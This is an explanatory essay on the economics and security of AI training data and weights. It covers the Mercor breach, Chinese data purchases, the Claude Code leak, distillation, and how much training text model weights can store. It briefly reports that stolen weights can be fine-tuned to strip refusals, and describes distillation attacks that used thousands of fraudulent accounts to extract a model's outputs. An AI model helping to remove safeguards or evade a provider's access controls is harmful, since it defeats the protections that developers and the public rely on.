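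Commissioned data costs the most, because people have to make it. Micro1 recruits programmers, lawyers, doctors, professors and financial analysts to review and correct a model's answers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI’s latest 20-something billionaire got his start at L.A. garage sales* (2026). Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from developers of foundation models, according to a report by The Information relayed in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. If that share held for the first half of 2026, the experts' work cost roughly $410 million.

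Some of this material isn't exclusive, however. Micro1 can sell certain ready-made datasets to several customers, according to Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch. A rival could buy these datasets, so a leak would give the rival a real advantage only if the leaked material included work that a developer had ordered for itself, along with the instructions the experts had followed.

### The Mercor breach

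In March 2026 hackers attacked Mercor, whose customers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Mercor has confirmed much less than the hackers claim. It acknowledged a breach, which may have exposed sensitive company and user data, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected by an attack on LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool, and that it had hired outside investigators. It did not confirm that any data had left its systems, according to TechInformed.

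All the information about the size and contents of the stolen data comes from Lapsus$, an extortion group. The Record reports that the group claimed hundreds of gigabytes, and that Mercor's spokesperson did not immediately answer questions about this. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) reports a later claim of about four terabytes. According to Clubic, the group offered 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of video interviews. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor after $10 billion Silicon Valley* describes a sample that TechCrunch saw, which included material referring to Slack and to support tickets, and two videos that supposedly showed contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

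About three-quarters of the claimed haul was video of interviews, and none of the three main items was called a training dataset. The source code or Slack messages could still contain instructions for a customer's project. According to Clubic, AI developers worried more about the labeling rules, the criteria for choosing data and the training strategies than about personal data. One Mercor project, code-named Chordus, taught Meta's models to check their answers against several web sources. A rival that obtained the instructions for such a project could learn what Meta was working on and hire its own experts to follow them, even without any finished examples.

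Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, as Wired first reported. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going, Google was assessing the extent of the breach, and Anthropic did not comment. Clubic argues that Meta would not have paused work with such an important supplier just as a precaution. But Meta had better alternatives than most customers, since it backs Scale AI, another supplier of training data. Wired cautioned that it was unclear whether the exposed data would meaningfully help a competitor.

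Futurism reports that contractors have filed five lawsuits, saying that Mercor could have leaked their addresses and Social Security numbers.

Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, thinks the data stolen from Mercor could be a bargain for a Chinese developer. The alleged price was $1 million for a nonexclusive copy, and Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. If the stolen data covered a good share of Mercor's projects, the contractors' pay alone would have been many times the price. Kannegieter also says that nobody outside knows how much annotated data leaked. The low price could equally mean that the sellers had little of it. The price may also mean little, since thieves can sell a nonexclusive copy many times and can't charge what the work cost.

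Mercor's business suffered less than Meta's reaction might suggest. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was 70 percent higher than a year earlier, although Meta had not come back by late July. Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026) reports that Mercor was in early talks to raise money at twice its valuation of the previous October. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* says it has since done so. Most of its customers evidently thought fresh data was worth the risk of another leak.

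### The dispute over Chinese customers

In December 2026 the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI criticized Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, which draws on Forbes, reports that Mercor's chief executive confirmed he had Chinese customers but put them at less than 1 percent of revenue. He denied helping anyone copy the models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

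The accusers compete with Mercor, and one of their companies, Scale AI, had already sued it. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) describes Scale AI's claim that a former executive downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, including strategies for a large customer, and shared them with Mercor when he moved there. Micro1's founder, Ali Ansari, has said that his company does not sell to Chinese developers and that the results of other companies' sales are visible in Moonshot's Kimi K3. Inc. Russia's summary of his remarks includes no measurement to support the claim about Kimi K3.

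Reporting points to a substantial trade in training data and environments. The newsletter ChinaTalk named nine American companies in connection with work for Chinese developers, and said that data it had reviewed indicated that Mercor sold Alibaba software-engineering environments. These are simulated workplaces that give a model tasks and grade its attempts, for use in reinforcement learning. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies. That estimate deserves some caution because it came from two entrepreneurs who said they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

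Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year in June. If the 1 percent figure for China's share of that revenue is also right, Mercor's Chinese sales are $20 million, or 4 percent of this $500 million trade. According to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, the company plans to open an office in Asia, partly to win Chinese model developers as customers.

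Mercor's share of the market matters less to the value of a leak than the fact that the market exists. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that environments from the American company Surge AI played a major role in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. A developer that can order this kind of data, have it adapted to its own model and order more the next month has little reason to pay extortionists for another company's unsorted files.

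### How much of the progress is secret

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, argued that people worried too little about protecting algorithmic secrets, which were arguably more important at the time than weights. He estimated that better algorithms had been cutting the compute needed for a given result by roughly a factor of three each year. After a few years without these improvements, a rival would need at least ten times as many chips to keep up. He also expected developers to run short of web text, and thought the leading companies were then inventing the methods that would overcome the shortage. He thought stolen weights would become critical later, once models could do AI research.

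By his argument, code is worth most to those who already have a lot of hardware. If a set of tricks has a multiplier of 1.5, a company with 100,000 chips gains the equivalent of another 50,000, while a university group with eight chips gains the equivalent of another four.

Later evidence casts doubt on how much of the measured progress comes from such tricks. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for that figure in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed one innovation at a time from small modern models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The innovations they tested explained less than a factor of ten, and others they took from the literature explained less than another factor of ten, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain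 unexplained.

They found much of the missing part by training models at several sizes. Most innovations saved about the same proportion of compute at every size, but the change from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the Transformer saved more the larger the model. The reason lies in how fast the loss falls. Suppose that the avoidable part of the loss falls as $aC^{-\alpha}$ with the old method and $bC^{-\beta}$ with the new one. Setting the two equal gives the compute that the old method would need to match the new one, and dividing by $C$ gives the multiplier:

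$$M(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,\beta/\alpha - 1}$$

If the exponents are equal, $C$ drops out and the multiplier is the same for everybody. If, for illustration, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\beta$ is 0.06, the multiplier grows by a factor of about 1.6 with each tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues included effects of this kind and could account for a 6,930-fold gain at the largest scale, most of it due to the Transformer.

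The largest single gain in the study came from the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, so it is already available to competitors. A small developer that stole a leading company's code would also gain much less than the headline figure. But the study can't confirm or refute Aschenbrenner's claim. It stops at 2023, measures only pre-training, and could include only public methods, so a company's best unpublished methods would be missing.

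One secret of the kind Aschenbrenner had in mind lasted about four months. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, but did not explain the training method. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way, and published its method. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that such methods are valuable, but it also suggests that a competitor that knows they exist can sometimes find them without stealing code.

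Training code contains details that papers leave out. DeepSeek's engineers reported two fixes for sudden jumps in the loss that they could not fully explain, and most companies would have kept quiet about them. A leak of training code would reveal dozens of such fixes at once, which could save a rival many failed runs. But each fix suits a particular architecture and cluster, so the rival would have to test for itself which ones help.

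### The Claude Code leak

In spring 2026 Anthropic accidentally released some of its own source code. According to Venable's *When Proprietary Code Escapes*, a law firm's analysis that relies on a PCWorld report, a packaging error in a release of Claude Code exposed more than 500,000 lines. This was the code for a product, a programming assistant that passes a user's request to a Claude model, which can then read files, edit them and run commands.

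A competitor could study how Anthropic words its instructions to the model, which tools it provides and how it decides when to ask the user for permission. These choices can noticeably affect how well a programming assistant works. The competitor would still have to supply a model, and the code could not make a weak model write good programs. The code would also lose value as Anthropic changed the product. Suno, for example, said that the code stolen from it was mostly out of date.

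Anthropic's first attempts to have the copies removed were too broad, and it later narrowed them. Venable warns companies not to mistake a takedown for recovery of the secret, because courts recognize that widespread disclosure can end trade-secret protection. Copyright survives a leak, but it covers only what people wrote or shaped. In the United States, code written entirely by an AI system generally has no copyright. A company that lets a model write its software could therefore have much less legal protection after a leak than its managers had assumed.

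### What stolen weights are good for

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues argue in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research institute RAND, that developers should guard the weights above all. Developers spend enormous sums on chips, data and research to produce the weights, and someone who copies them gets the benefit of the whole investment and pays only to run the model. Whoever has the copy can also train it a little further to remove its refusals, and the developer can neither switch it off nor see what anyone does with it.

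RAND was mainly concerned with misuse and national security, and its argument is strongest there. A commercial rival would find it harder to profit from stolen weights. It could not openly sell a copy of Claude, and customers or Anthropic would probably recognize the model from its answers. But it could use the copy privately to write code or generate training data. The hardware would not be a great obstacle for a company. The largest K2-Horizon model is 758 gigabytes, so it would need at least ten 80-gigabyte chips, not counting working memory.

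The best-documented leak of weights happened in 2023. Meta announced LLaMA in February and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them on the message board 4chan, as Vincent reported for The Verge in *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Training the largest version had taken about a million chip-hours, but now anyone could download it. Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that ran the smallest version on an ordinary laptop.

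OpenAI and Google, Meta's strongest competitors, gained little from the weights because they already had capable models. The leak mainly helped hobbyists, students and small companies, who had nothing comparable. In a memo that SemiAnalysis published in May 2023, a Google employee warned that outsiders were improving on LLaMA faster than Google could respond. He thought Meta was the one clear winner, because so many people were now working on its design for free. In July, less than five months after the leak, Meta released Llama 2 for most commercial uses, and the leaked weights lost nearly all their remaining value.

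The value of stolen weights depends on how much better the model is than those anyone can download, which now include models as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A closed model that is only slightly better is worth little to steal, whatever it cost to train. The best closed models may still be worth a great deal, especially for tasks that open models cannot do.

### Distillation

A competitor can also get at another company's investment without a leak, by training its own model on the other model's outputs. This is distillation. In the simplest version, the competitor sends the stronger model (the teacher) a large number of questions, keeps the answers and fine-tunes its own model (the student) on them. With the teacher's weights it can do better, because it can see how probable the teacher considered every possible next token. The student then trains to reduce

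$$L_{\text{distill}} = -\sum_{v} q(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

at each position, where $q(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$ and $p(v)$ is the student's. A written answer contains only the one token that the teacher picked. The full list of probabilities also contains the alternatives it nearly picked, so the student learns more from each position. Someone who steals weights therefore gets a better teacher than a paying customer does.

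The method became popular soon after the LLaMA leak. In March 2023 Stanford researchers built Alpaca for less than $600 by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Alpaca seemed surprisingly close to the OpenAI model, but *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that models of this kind mostly picked up the style of the model they copied. Human raters liked their confident answers, but the models improved little on tests of factual knowledge in subjects that the copied examples did not cover.

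Reasoning has turned out to be easier to transfer. For its report on R1, DeepSeek separately tested two ways of improving an open model with 32 billion parameters. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought it to 47.0 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition. Fine-tuning it instead on examples produced with R1, from a set of about 800,000, brought it to 72.6 percent. At that size, copying a stronger model worked much better than repeating the expensive method that had produced it. The result also fits Betker's view, since the fine-tuned model came to behave like R1 by learning from R1's text, without access to R1's training code.

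DeepSeek expressly allowed others to distill R1, while OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models. A customer that does so anyway is breaking a contract, but OpenAI may have few other grounds to sue if AI-generated text generally has no copyright, as Venable says of American law.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI has raised similar concerns with a committee of the US House of Representatives. Anthropic's numbers come from its own investigation of companies it competes with, and they do not measure how much the exchanges improved anyone's model. If each exchange had 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, about 5 percent of what the K2 Team used to fine-tune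 its largest model. That would be a lot of high-quality material for one skill, such as programming, but it would not replace a pre-training corpus.

Kannegieter concludes that if competitors can distill models and steal expert data, access to computing power matters even more for staying ahead in the long run, and strong export controls become more urgent. This applies to a leaked corpus or leaked training code, which a competitor would need a large cluster to use, but less to leaked weights, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

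Distillation also requires querying the teacher model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would withhold Claude Mythos Preview from release because of the model's potential for cyberattacks. A competitor without access could not query such a model, so distillation would not be a substitute for stealing its weights.

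## Why do the weights hold only a small part of the training text?

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of the model's abilities but only a small part of its training text. A large model's weights cannot hold the whole corpus because they are smaller than the corpus, even when the text is compressed very well. The difference in size depends on how many bits a parameter can actually store and how many bits of information the corpus contains.

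### A limit from counting

Let $X$ be the corpus and $W$ the weights. The mutual information $I(X;W)$ is the number of bits by which knowing the weights reduces a reader's uncertainty about the corpus. It obeys

$$I(X;W) \le H(W) \le bN$$

Here $H(W)$, the entropy, is the average number of bits in the shortest description of the weights, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $b$ is the number of bits the file uses for each. A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each can therefore hold at most 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes, of information about its corpus, whatever the training method.

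A file of $n$ bits can take $2^n$ different forms. If there are more possible corpora than that, some of them must lead to the same file, and nobody could tell from the file which one the developer had used.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this limit for individual texts. It defines memorization as the information the weights hold about one particular text, excluding whatever general knowledge of the language would predict, since a model may complete a sentence correctly without ever having seen it. If the texts are independent samples, the memorized amounts for all of them add up to no more than $H(W)$, so capacity used to memorize one novel is not available for another.

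### How prediction becomes compression

Counting characters greatly overstates the information in a corpus, because text is predictable. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, gives a better measure by turning any program that predicts text into one that compresses it. It represents a whole message as a single number between 0 and 1.

*Language Models as Zero-shot Lossless Gradient Compressors* (2024) uses a toy alphabet in which A has a probability of 0.8 and B has 0.2. The encoder gives A the first 80 percent of the interval from 0 to 1 and B the rest. If the message starts with A, the encoder keeps the part from 0 to 0.8 and divides it in the same proportions. After a second A, it keeps 0 to 0.64. If the next symbol is B, it keeps 0.512 to 0.64. Any number in that interval identifies the message AAB to anyone who knows the probabilities and the length of the message.

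A likely symbol shrinks the interval a little and an unlikely one shrinks it a lot, and it takes more digits to name a number in a narrow interval. The final width is the product of all the probabilities, so the number of bits needed is about

$$\ell(x) = -\sum_{t}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

A sequence of ten symbols, eight As and two Bs, ends in an interval 0.0067 wide. Eight bits are enough to specify a number in that interval, compared with 10 bits at one bit per symbol.

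In a language model, the symbols are tokens and the probabilities change at every step. The sum $\ell(x)$, called the code length, is the model's loss multiplied by the number of tokens. Training that lowers the loss therefore shortens the code, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) points out. Large models compress text very well. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, compresses it much better than the common program gzip, according to *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025).

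To recover the text, the receiver runs the same model, finds the token whose slice of the interval contains the number, writes that token down and repeats the procedure for the next one. This restores the text exactly, but it requires both the model and the number, so the compressed size has to include both.

A thief who has only the weights lacks the number that encodes a given passage. Decoding a random number still produces fluent text, because this is equivalent to letting the model write freely, but it is very unlikely to produce that passage. If the model needs 2.7 bits per token to encode a passage of 100 tokens, the code is 270 bits long, and a thief would need about $2^{270}$ attempts, or $10^{81}$, to hit on it by chance. The code is short enough to find this way only if the model has memorized the passage.

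### How many bits a parameter holds

File size gives an upper limit, but training may use only part of the space. To measure how much it uses, Morris and colleagues needed texts that no general knowledge could help to predict. They generated sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries exactly 704. No sequence gives any information about another, and a model that encodes one in fewer than 704 bits must have stored something about it:

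$$\text{memorized bits} = \sum_{x}\bigl(704 - \ell(x)\bigr)$$

The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models, with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, for a million steps on datasets of many sizes. When the dataset was small, a model stored all of it. As the dataset grew, the total amount stored rose and then leveled off near a maximum, which is the model's capacity. One model with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 complete training sequences.

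The models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Each parameter occupied 16 bits, so the models used less than a quarter of that space to store sequences. Training with 32-bit parameters raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

The study covers hundreds of models, from 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. The capacity figure comes from the small models. The study used the largest ones only to test a related prediction about how well outsiders can tell whether a text was in the training data.

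The figure also reflects only what training achieved. Gradient descent may miss a better way to arrange the weights, so Morris and colleagues call the figure a lower bound on capacity. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) tested how much the length of training matters, using another small model and the same kind of random sequences. The model held 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. The last result is close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found with 32-bit weights. By the end, doubling the training added only a few percent, so longer training might raise the figure a little but seems unlikely to double it.

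On real text, memorization first rises with the size of the dataset and then falls. Morris and colleagues trained models on web text without duplicates and measured how much of a sequence a model had memorized by how many fewer bits it needed to encode the sequence than a much stronger model trained on more data. When the dataset exceeded a model's capacity, the model began to do better on text it had never seen, plausibly because a model without room for each sequence separately has to find patterns that many of them share.

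### Why other studies get lower figures

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, define capacity in terms of facts that a model can use. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and workplace, and trained models on short biographies of them. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

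This figure is lower because Allen-Zhu and Li varied the wording of their biographies between presentations and counted only the facts, while Morris and colleagues counted every token. A person's details carry about 47 bits, since there are 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, and the employer determines the workplace. The wording, which somebody would also need to recover the original text, adds about 43 bits, since each detail has 50 possible sentences and the six sentences can come in any order.

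*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) found only 0.785 bits per parameter. The models had two layers and were trained on short problems from modular arithmetic (arithmetic on the remainders after division) with random answers. The measurement counted only the answer, which is under 7 bits when the divisor is the prime number 113, and left out what the model had to store to tell the problems apart. Each example therefore had about one-hundredth as much information to store as one of Morris's sequences, which probably explains much of the difference.

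| Study | What the models learned | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | Every token | 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random sequences | Every token | 3.95 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | The facts, in any wording | 2 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers to short problems | The answer only | 0.785 |

The figures from random sequences are the right ones for estimating how much text a thief could recover from the weights, and they also give the highest estimate.

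In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which all four figures assume. They attribute earlier results to short training and poorly tuned settings. For datasets of 45 to 49,920 random facts, they searched for the narrowest one-layer model that could learn every fact, allowing up to 40,000 passes through the data. The width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They suggest that large models may therefore be able to store much more than earlier estimates indicate.

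But their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In their experiments the vocabulary grew with the number of facts, and the table grew with it, so the complete model did not necessarily store more per parameter than before. They also cite a proof that roughly $\sqrt{N}$ parameters are enough to memorize $N$ facts. A million yes-or-no facts would then take about a thousand parameters, but each would have to hold about a thousand bits, and real parameters have 16 or 32. No training method can make a model store more than its file size allows, although Basareh and colleagues may be right that better training would use more of that capacity.

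### How much of a corpus fits

A model with 8 billion parameters, at 3.6 bits each, can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Models of this size have been trained on 15 trillion tokens. If each token takes 2.7 bits to encode even with general knowledge of language, the corpus contains about 40 trillion bits, or 5 terabytes, that this knowledge can't predict. The weights could hold at most about 0.07 percent of that.

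The figure of 2.7 bits a token is an assumption, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. At 2 bits a token the share would be 0.10 percent, and at 3.5 bits it would be 0.05 percent. The table repeats the calculation for larger models. Its last column shows how much would fit if training could use all 16 bits of every parameter, rather than the measured capacity.

| Model | Training tokens | Information in the text | Room at 3.6 bits per parameter | Largest share that fits | Share if all 16 bits were usable |
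|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 5.1 TB | 3.6 GB | 0.07% | 0.3% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.9 TB | 14 GB | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| K2-Horizon, 379 billion | 15.1 trillion | 5.1 TB | 171 GB | 3.3% | 15% |
| 405 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 5.1 TB | 182 GB | 3.6% | 16% |
| 1 trillion parameters | 15 trillion | 5.1 TB | 450 GB | 9% | 40% |

A small model's weights file is too small to hold more than a small part of the training text. The file of a trillion-parameter model would be large enough for 40 percent of the text, so its size alone doesn't show that the model holds only a small part. The claim that such a model can hold less than a tenth relies on a measured capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, which comes from models at least 50,000 times smaller.

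Many of the largest models are also mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested how many obscure facts open models know and found that the total number of parameters predicts this better than the number used per token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a mixture with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less information than an ordinary model of the same total size. So it seems reasonable to count all the parameters, but neither result shows that 3.6 bits per parameter is still right for a model with a trillion parameters.

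By the same method, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, could hold at most about 6.5 percent of the information in its corpus. Anyone trying to reconstruct the whole corpus from the published weights would have to get at least 93 percent of the information from somewhere else, so DeepSeek did not release a scrambled copy of the corpus when it published the weights.

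The weights also have to hold grammar, arithmetic and everything else the model can do, which leaves less room for particular texts and lowers these percentages. Repetition in the corpus raises them, because the calculation counts a repeated passage every time it occurs, although a model needs to store it only once. If half the corpus consisted of repeats, the share of distinct text that could fit would double.

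Other published comparisons measure the size of the training text differently. Morris and colleagues put 15 trillion tokens at about 7 terabytes on disk. That is 3.7 bits per token, far too little for ordinary text, which would take up about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) allows 17 bits per token, enough to pick one out of a vocabulary of 128,000. On that basis, the training text of Meta's Llama 3 70B is about 230 times the size of its weights. (The paper prints both sizes a million times too large, so the ratio is still right.) But a token would need 17 bits only if it were completely unpredictable. At 2.7 bits per token, the text is about 36 times the size of the weights.

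### Why whole books can still be inside

Training doesn't divide a model's storage evenly among its texts, so a model with room for only 0.07 percent of its training text could still store some books whole. At the same 2.7 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens contains about 270,000 bits, or 34 kilobytes. The 8-billion-parameter model has room for over 100,000 such novels if it stores nothing else. The roughly 482,000 books in the Anthropic settlement would need about 16 gigabytes at that length, less than a tenth of the room in a 405-billion-parameter model. Researchers have got some models to reproduce long stretches of particular books.

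Repetition is one reason some texts get much more space than others. Storing a passage takes the same space however often it occurs, but lowers the loss at every occurrence. If a novel appears once among 15 trillion tokens, memorizing it completely would lower the average loss by about 0.00000002 bits. If a thousand copies remain after filtering, the reduction is a thousand times larger, and storing the novel still takes 34 kilobytes. Removing duplicates therefore makes a model less likely to memorize a text.

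Rare text can also take up disproportionate space in the weights. Morris and colleagues examined the passages that a 20-million-parameter model had memorized most from deduplicated English web text. Seventeen of the top twenty contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token. Its training on English did little to help it predict such passages, so it could lower its loss on them only by storing them.

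How much a model stores from a text also depends on the rest of the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful facts with seven times as many tokens of junk. When each useful fact appeared 100 times in training, the model stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as it would have without the junk. Adding a marker to the start of every useful passage, similar to the web address of a reliable site, raised that fraction to half. A model can therefore use more of its capacity for one source than for another, even if the sources aren't labeled by quality.

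The low percentages also apply only to pre-training text. Post-training sets are much smaller, and some would fit completely in the weights. At 2.7 bits per token, the 330 billion tokens of fine-tuning examples for the largest K2-Horizon model contain about 111 gigabytes of information, and the model has room for 171. The model did not necessarily store them, since Song and Ye found that some models with enough room to memorize a set of arithmetic problems learned the general rule straight away. But if a developer fine-tunes on a few thousand confidential documents, the weights have room for all of them, so the size of the weights doesn't protect the documents.

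Even a small add-on file may have room for a lot of private text. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Tan and colleagues found that LoRA adapters on a small model stored 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter. An adapter with 1.15 million parameters on a larger Qwen model stored about 2.3 million bits, which would be enough for eight novels.

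How much an adapter stores also depends on how it is trained. Tan and colleagues hid random secrets in some training examples. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92 percent of the information in the two-digit secrets. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, stored none, because the model rarely or never earned a reward for guessing a secret.

### What training keeps

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, argue that training as a whole is lossy compression, which saves space by permanently discarding what is unimportant for some purpose. An MP3 file leaves out sounds that people can't hear, and a JPEG image leaves out subtle differences in color. By this account, a language model keeps what helps it predict text and discards the rest.

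Their theory, the information bottleneck, concerns the representation $Z$, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads. The best representation for a given purpose is the one that minimizes

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z)$$

where $X$ is now the text the model has just read and $Y$ is the text that follows. The first term measures how much the model retains about what it read, and the second how much that tells it about what comes next. The number $\beta$ sets how much the second matters compared with the first. If it is near zero, the cheapest solution is to forget everything, and if it is very large, the representation keeps every detail that could help with prediction.

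The theory predicts two phases of training, in which the representation first gains information about what comes next, then sheds details of the input that don't help predict it. Conklin and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of web text through saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model in the Olmo family, and found both phases. The second began about when the loss stopped falling quickly. Most of what the representations retained concerned the current token and the few before it. A model with a billion parameters went through the first phase but never properly completed the second.

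They then compared 47 open-weight models. Models that held more information about the following text for each bit they retained from the input tended to score higher on six benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52. This suggests that discarding information that doesn't help predict the following text improves a model, but the correlation can't prove it because the models also differ in data and training.

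The results show less about recovering a corpus than the paper's title suggests. Conklin and colleagues measured what a model retains while it reads a passage, not what the weights retain from training. A model that had memorized an entire novel could produce the same graphs. Conklin's companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, lists what each kind of compression loses, and the entry for the language model is a question mark.

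The theory is also controversial. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge earlier studies in which the second phase depended on a choice in the network's design, and others in which networks did well on new data without compressing. Their own experiments show the phases in several large language models, which the earlier studies had not examined.

### Is a language model a blurry JPEG?

The writer Ted Chiang made the comparison with lossy compression famous in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), which begins with a photocopier at a German construction company. A floor plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square meters, but in the copy all three were labeled 14.13. To save space, the machine had stored similar-looking patches of the image only once. The copied labels were sharp, so nobody could tell by looking at them that two were wrong.

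Chiang thought that ChatGPT had kept the web in a similar way. In the longer extract in Pixel Envy's *Large Language Models Are Blurry JPEGs of the Web*, he wrote that anyone looking for an exact sequence of bits would find only an approximation. The capacity figures support this for nearly all of the corpus. The weights keep little of a typical web page that occurs once, beyond what it had in common with other pages and perhaps a few facts.

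However, the claim is wrong as a general rule, because models also store some text exactly. Franceschelli and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B on "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously," a sentence the linguist Noam Chomsky made up to be grammatical but meaningless. After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 0.2, compared with 0.003 for "red". It gave each later token in the sentence a probability above 0.9. Arithmetic coding could therefore store everything after the first word in about 2.5 bits. Knowledge of English alone could not make such a strange sentence this predictable, so the model must have memorized it, probably because many linguistics texts quote it.

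A language model keeps a few parts of its training text in perfect detail and only the rough shape of the rest. Franceschelli and colleagues describe this as compressing different texts "at different levels of lossiness". A JPEG, by contrast, uses much the same quality setting for the whole picture.

In a passage quoted in NextDraft's *Blurred Speech*, Chiang also used his comparison to explain hallucinations, the false answers that chatbots give with apparent confidence. This part of the comparison holds up better, because a model always has some probability for every possible next token and so can produce a plausible answer whether or not it stored the true one. Li gives the example of Hackergame, a computer security contest at a Chinese university, which he and a few colleagues had long been asking new models about. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the names of its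 challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. Someone who didn't know the contest could find both answers equally convincing.

Other critics accept that models compress but reject Chiang's conclusion that models only appear to understand. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that compression could be how a model forms useful representations of the world, so calling a model a compressor does not show that it lacks them. This dispute does not affect how much text is in the weights.

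Whether the compression is uneven matters legally. Franceschelli and colleagues suggest that if weights are compressed training data, copyright law might treat them as a copy of that data or a work derived from it. The argument is fairly strong for a book that a model can reproduce at length. But if a book only slightly improved the model's English, the weights contain almost nothing from it that a court could compare with the original.

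## Can training be run backwards from the weights?

Researchers have run training backwards for some small networks and rebuilt the images the networks learned from. These methods depend on conditions that do not hold in language model pre-training, where they fail for two separate reasons.

Most of the information in the training corpus is missing from the weights. By the capacity figures above, a large model's weights have room for less than a tenth of the corpus, and no algorithm or amount of computing power could recover the rest. Other information is in the weights but would take a lot of computation to find, much as the prime factors of a large number are fully determined but hard to work out. A better algorithm or a bigger computer would help with that search.

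### Different data, same result

Fitting a straight line to points shows how information gets lost. The line $y = a + bx$ has two parameters, usually chosen to minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points. For the points (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), the best line is $y = 0.5 + 0.5x$. The points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 2) give the same line. Raising the two outer points by any amount and lowering the middle one by twice as much leaves the line unchanged.

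So someone who has the line can't work out the heights of the points, even if they know every point's horizontal position. The fit depends on the heights only through two totals, which countless sets of heights share.

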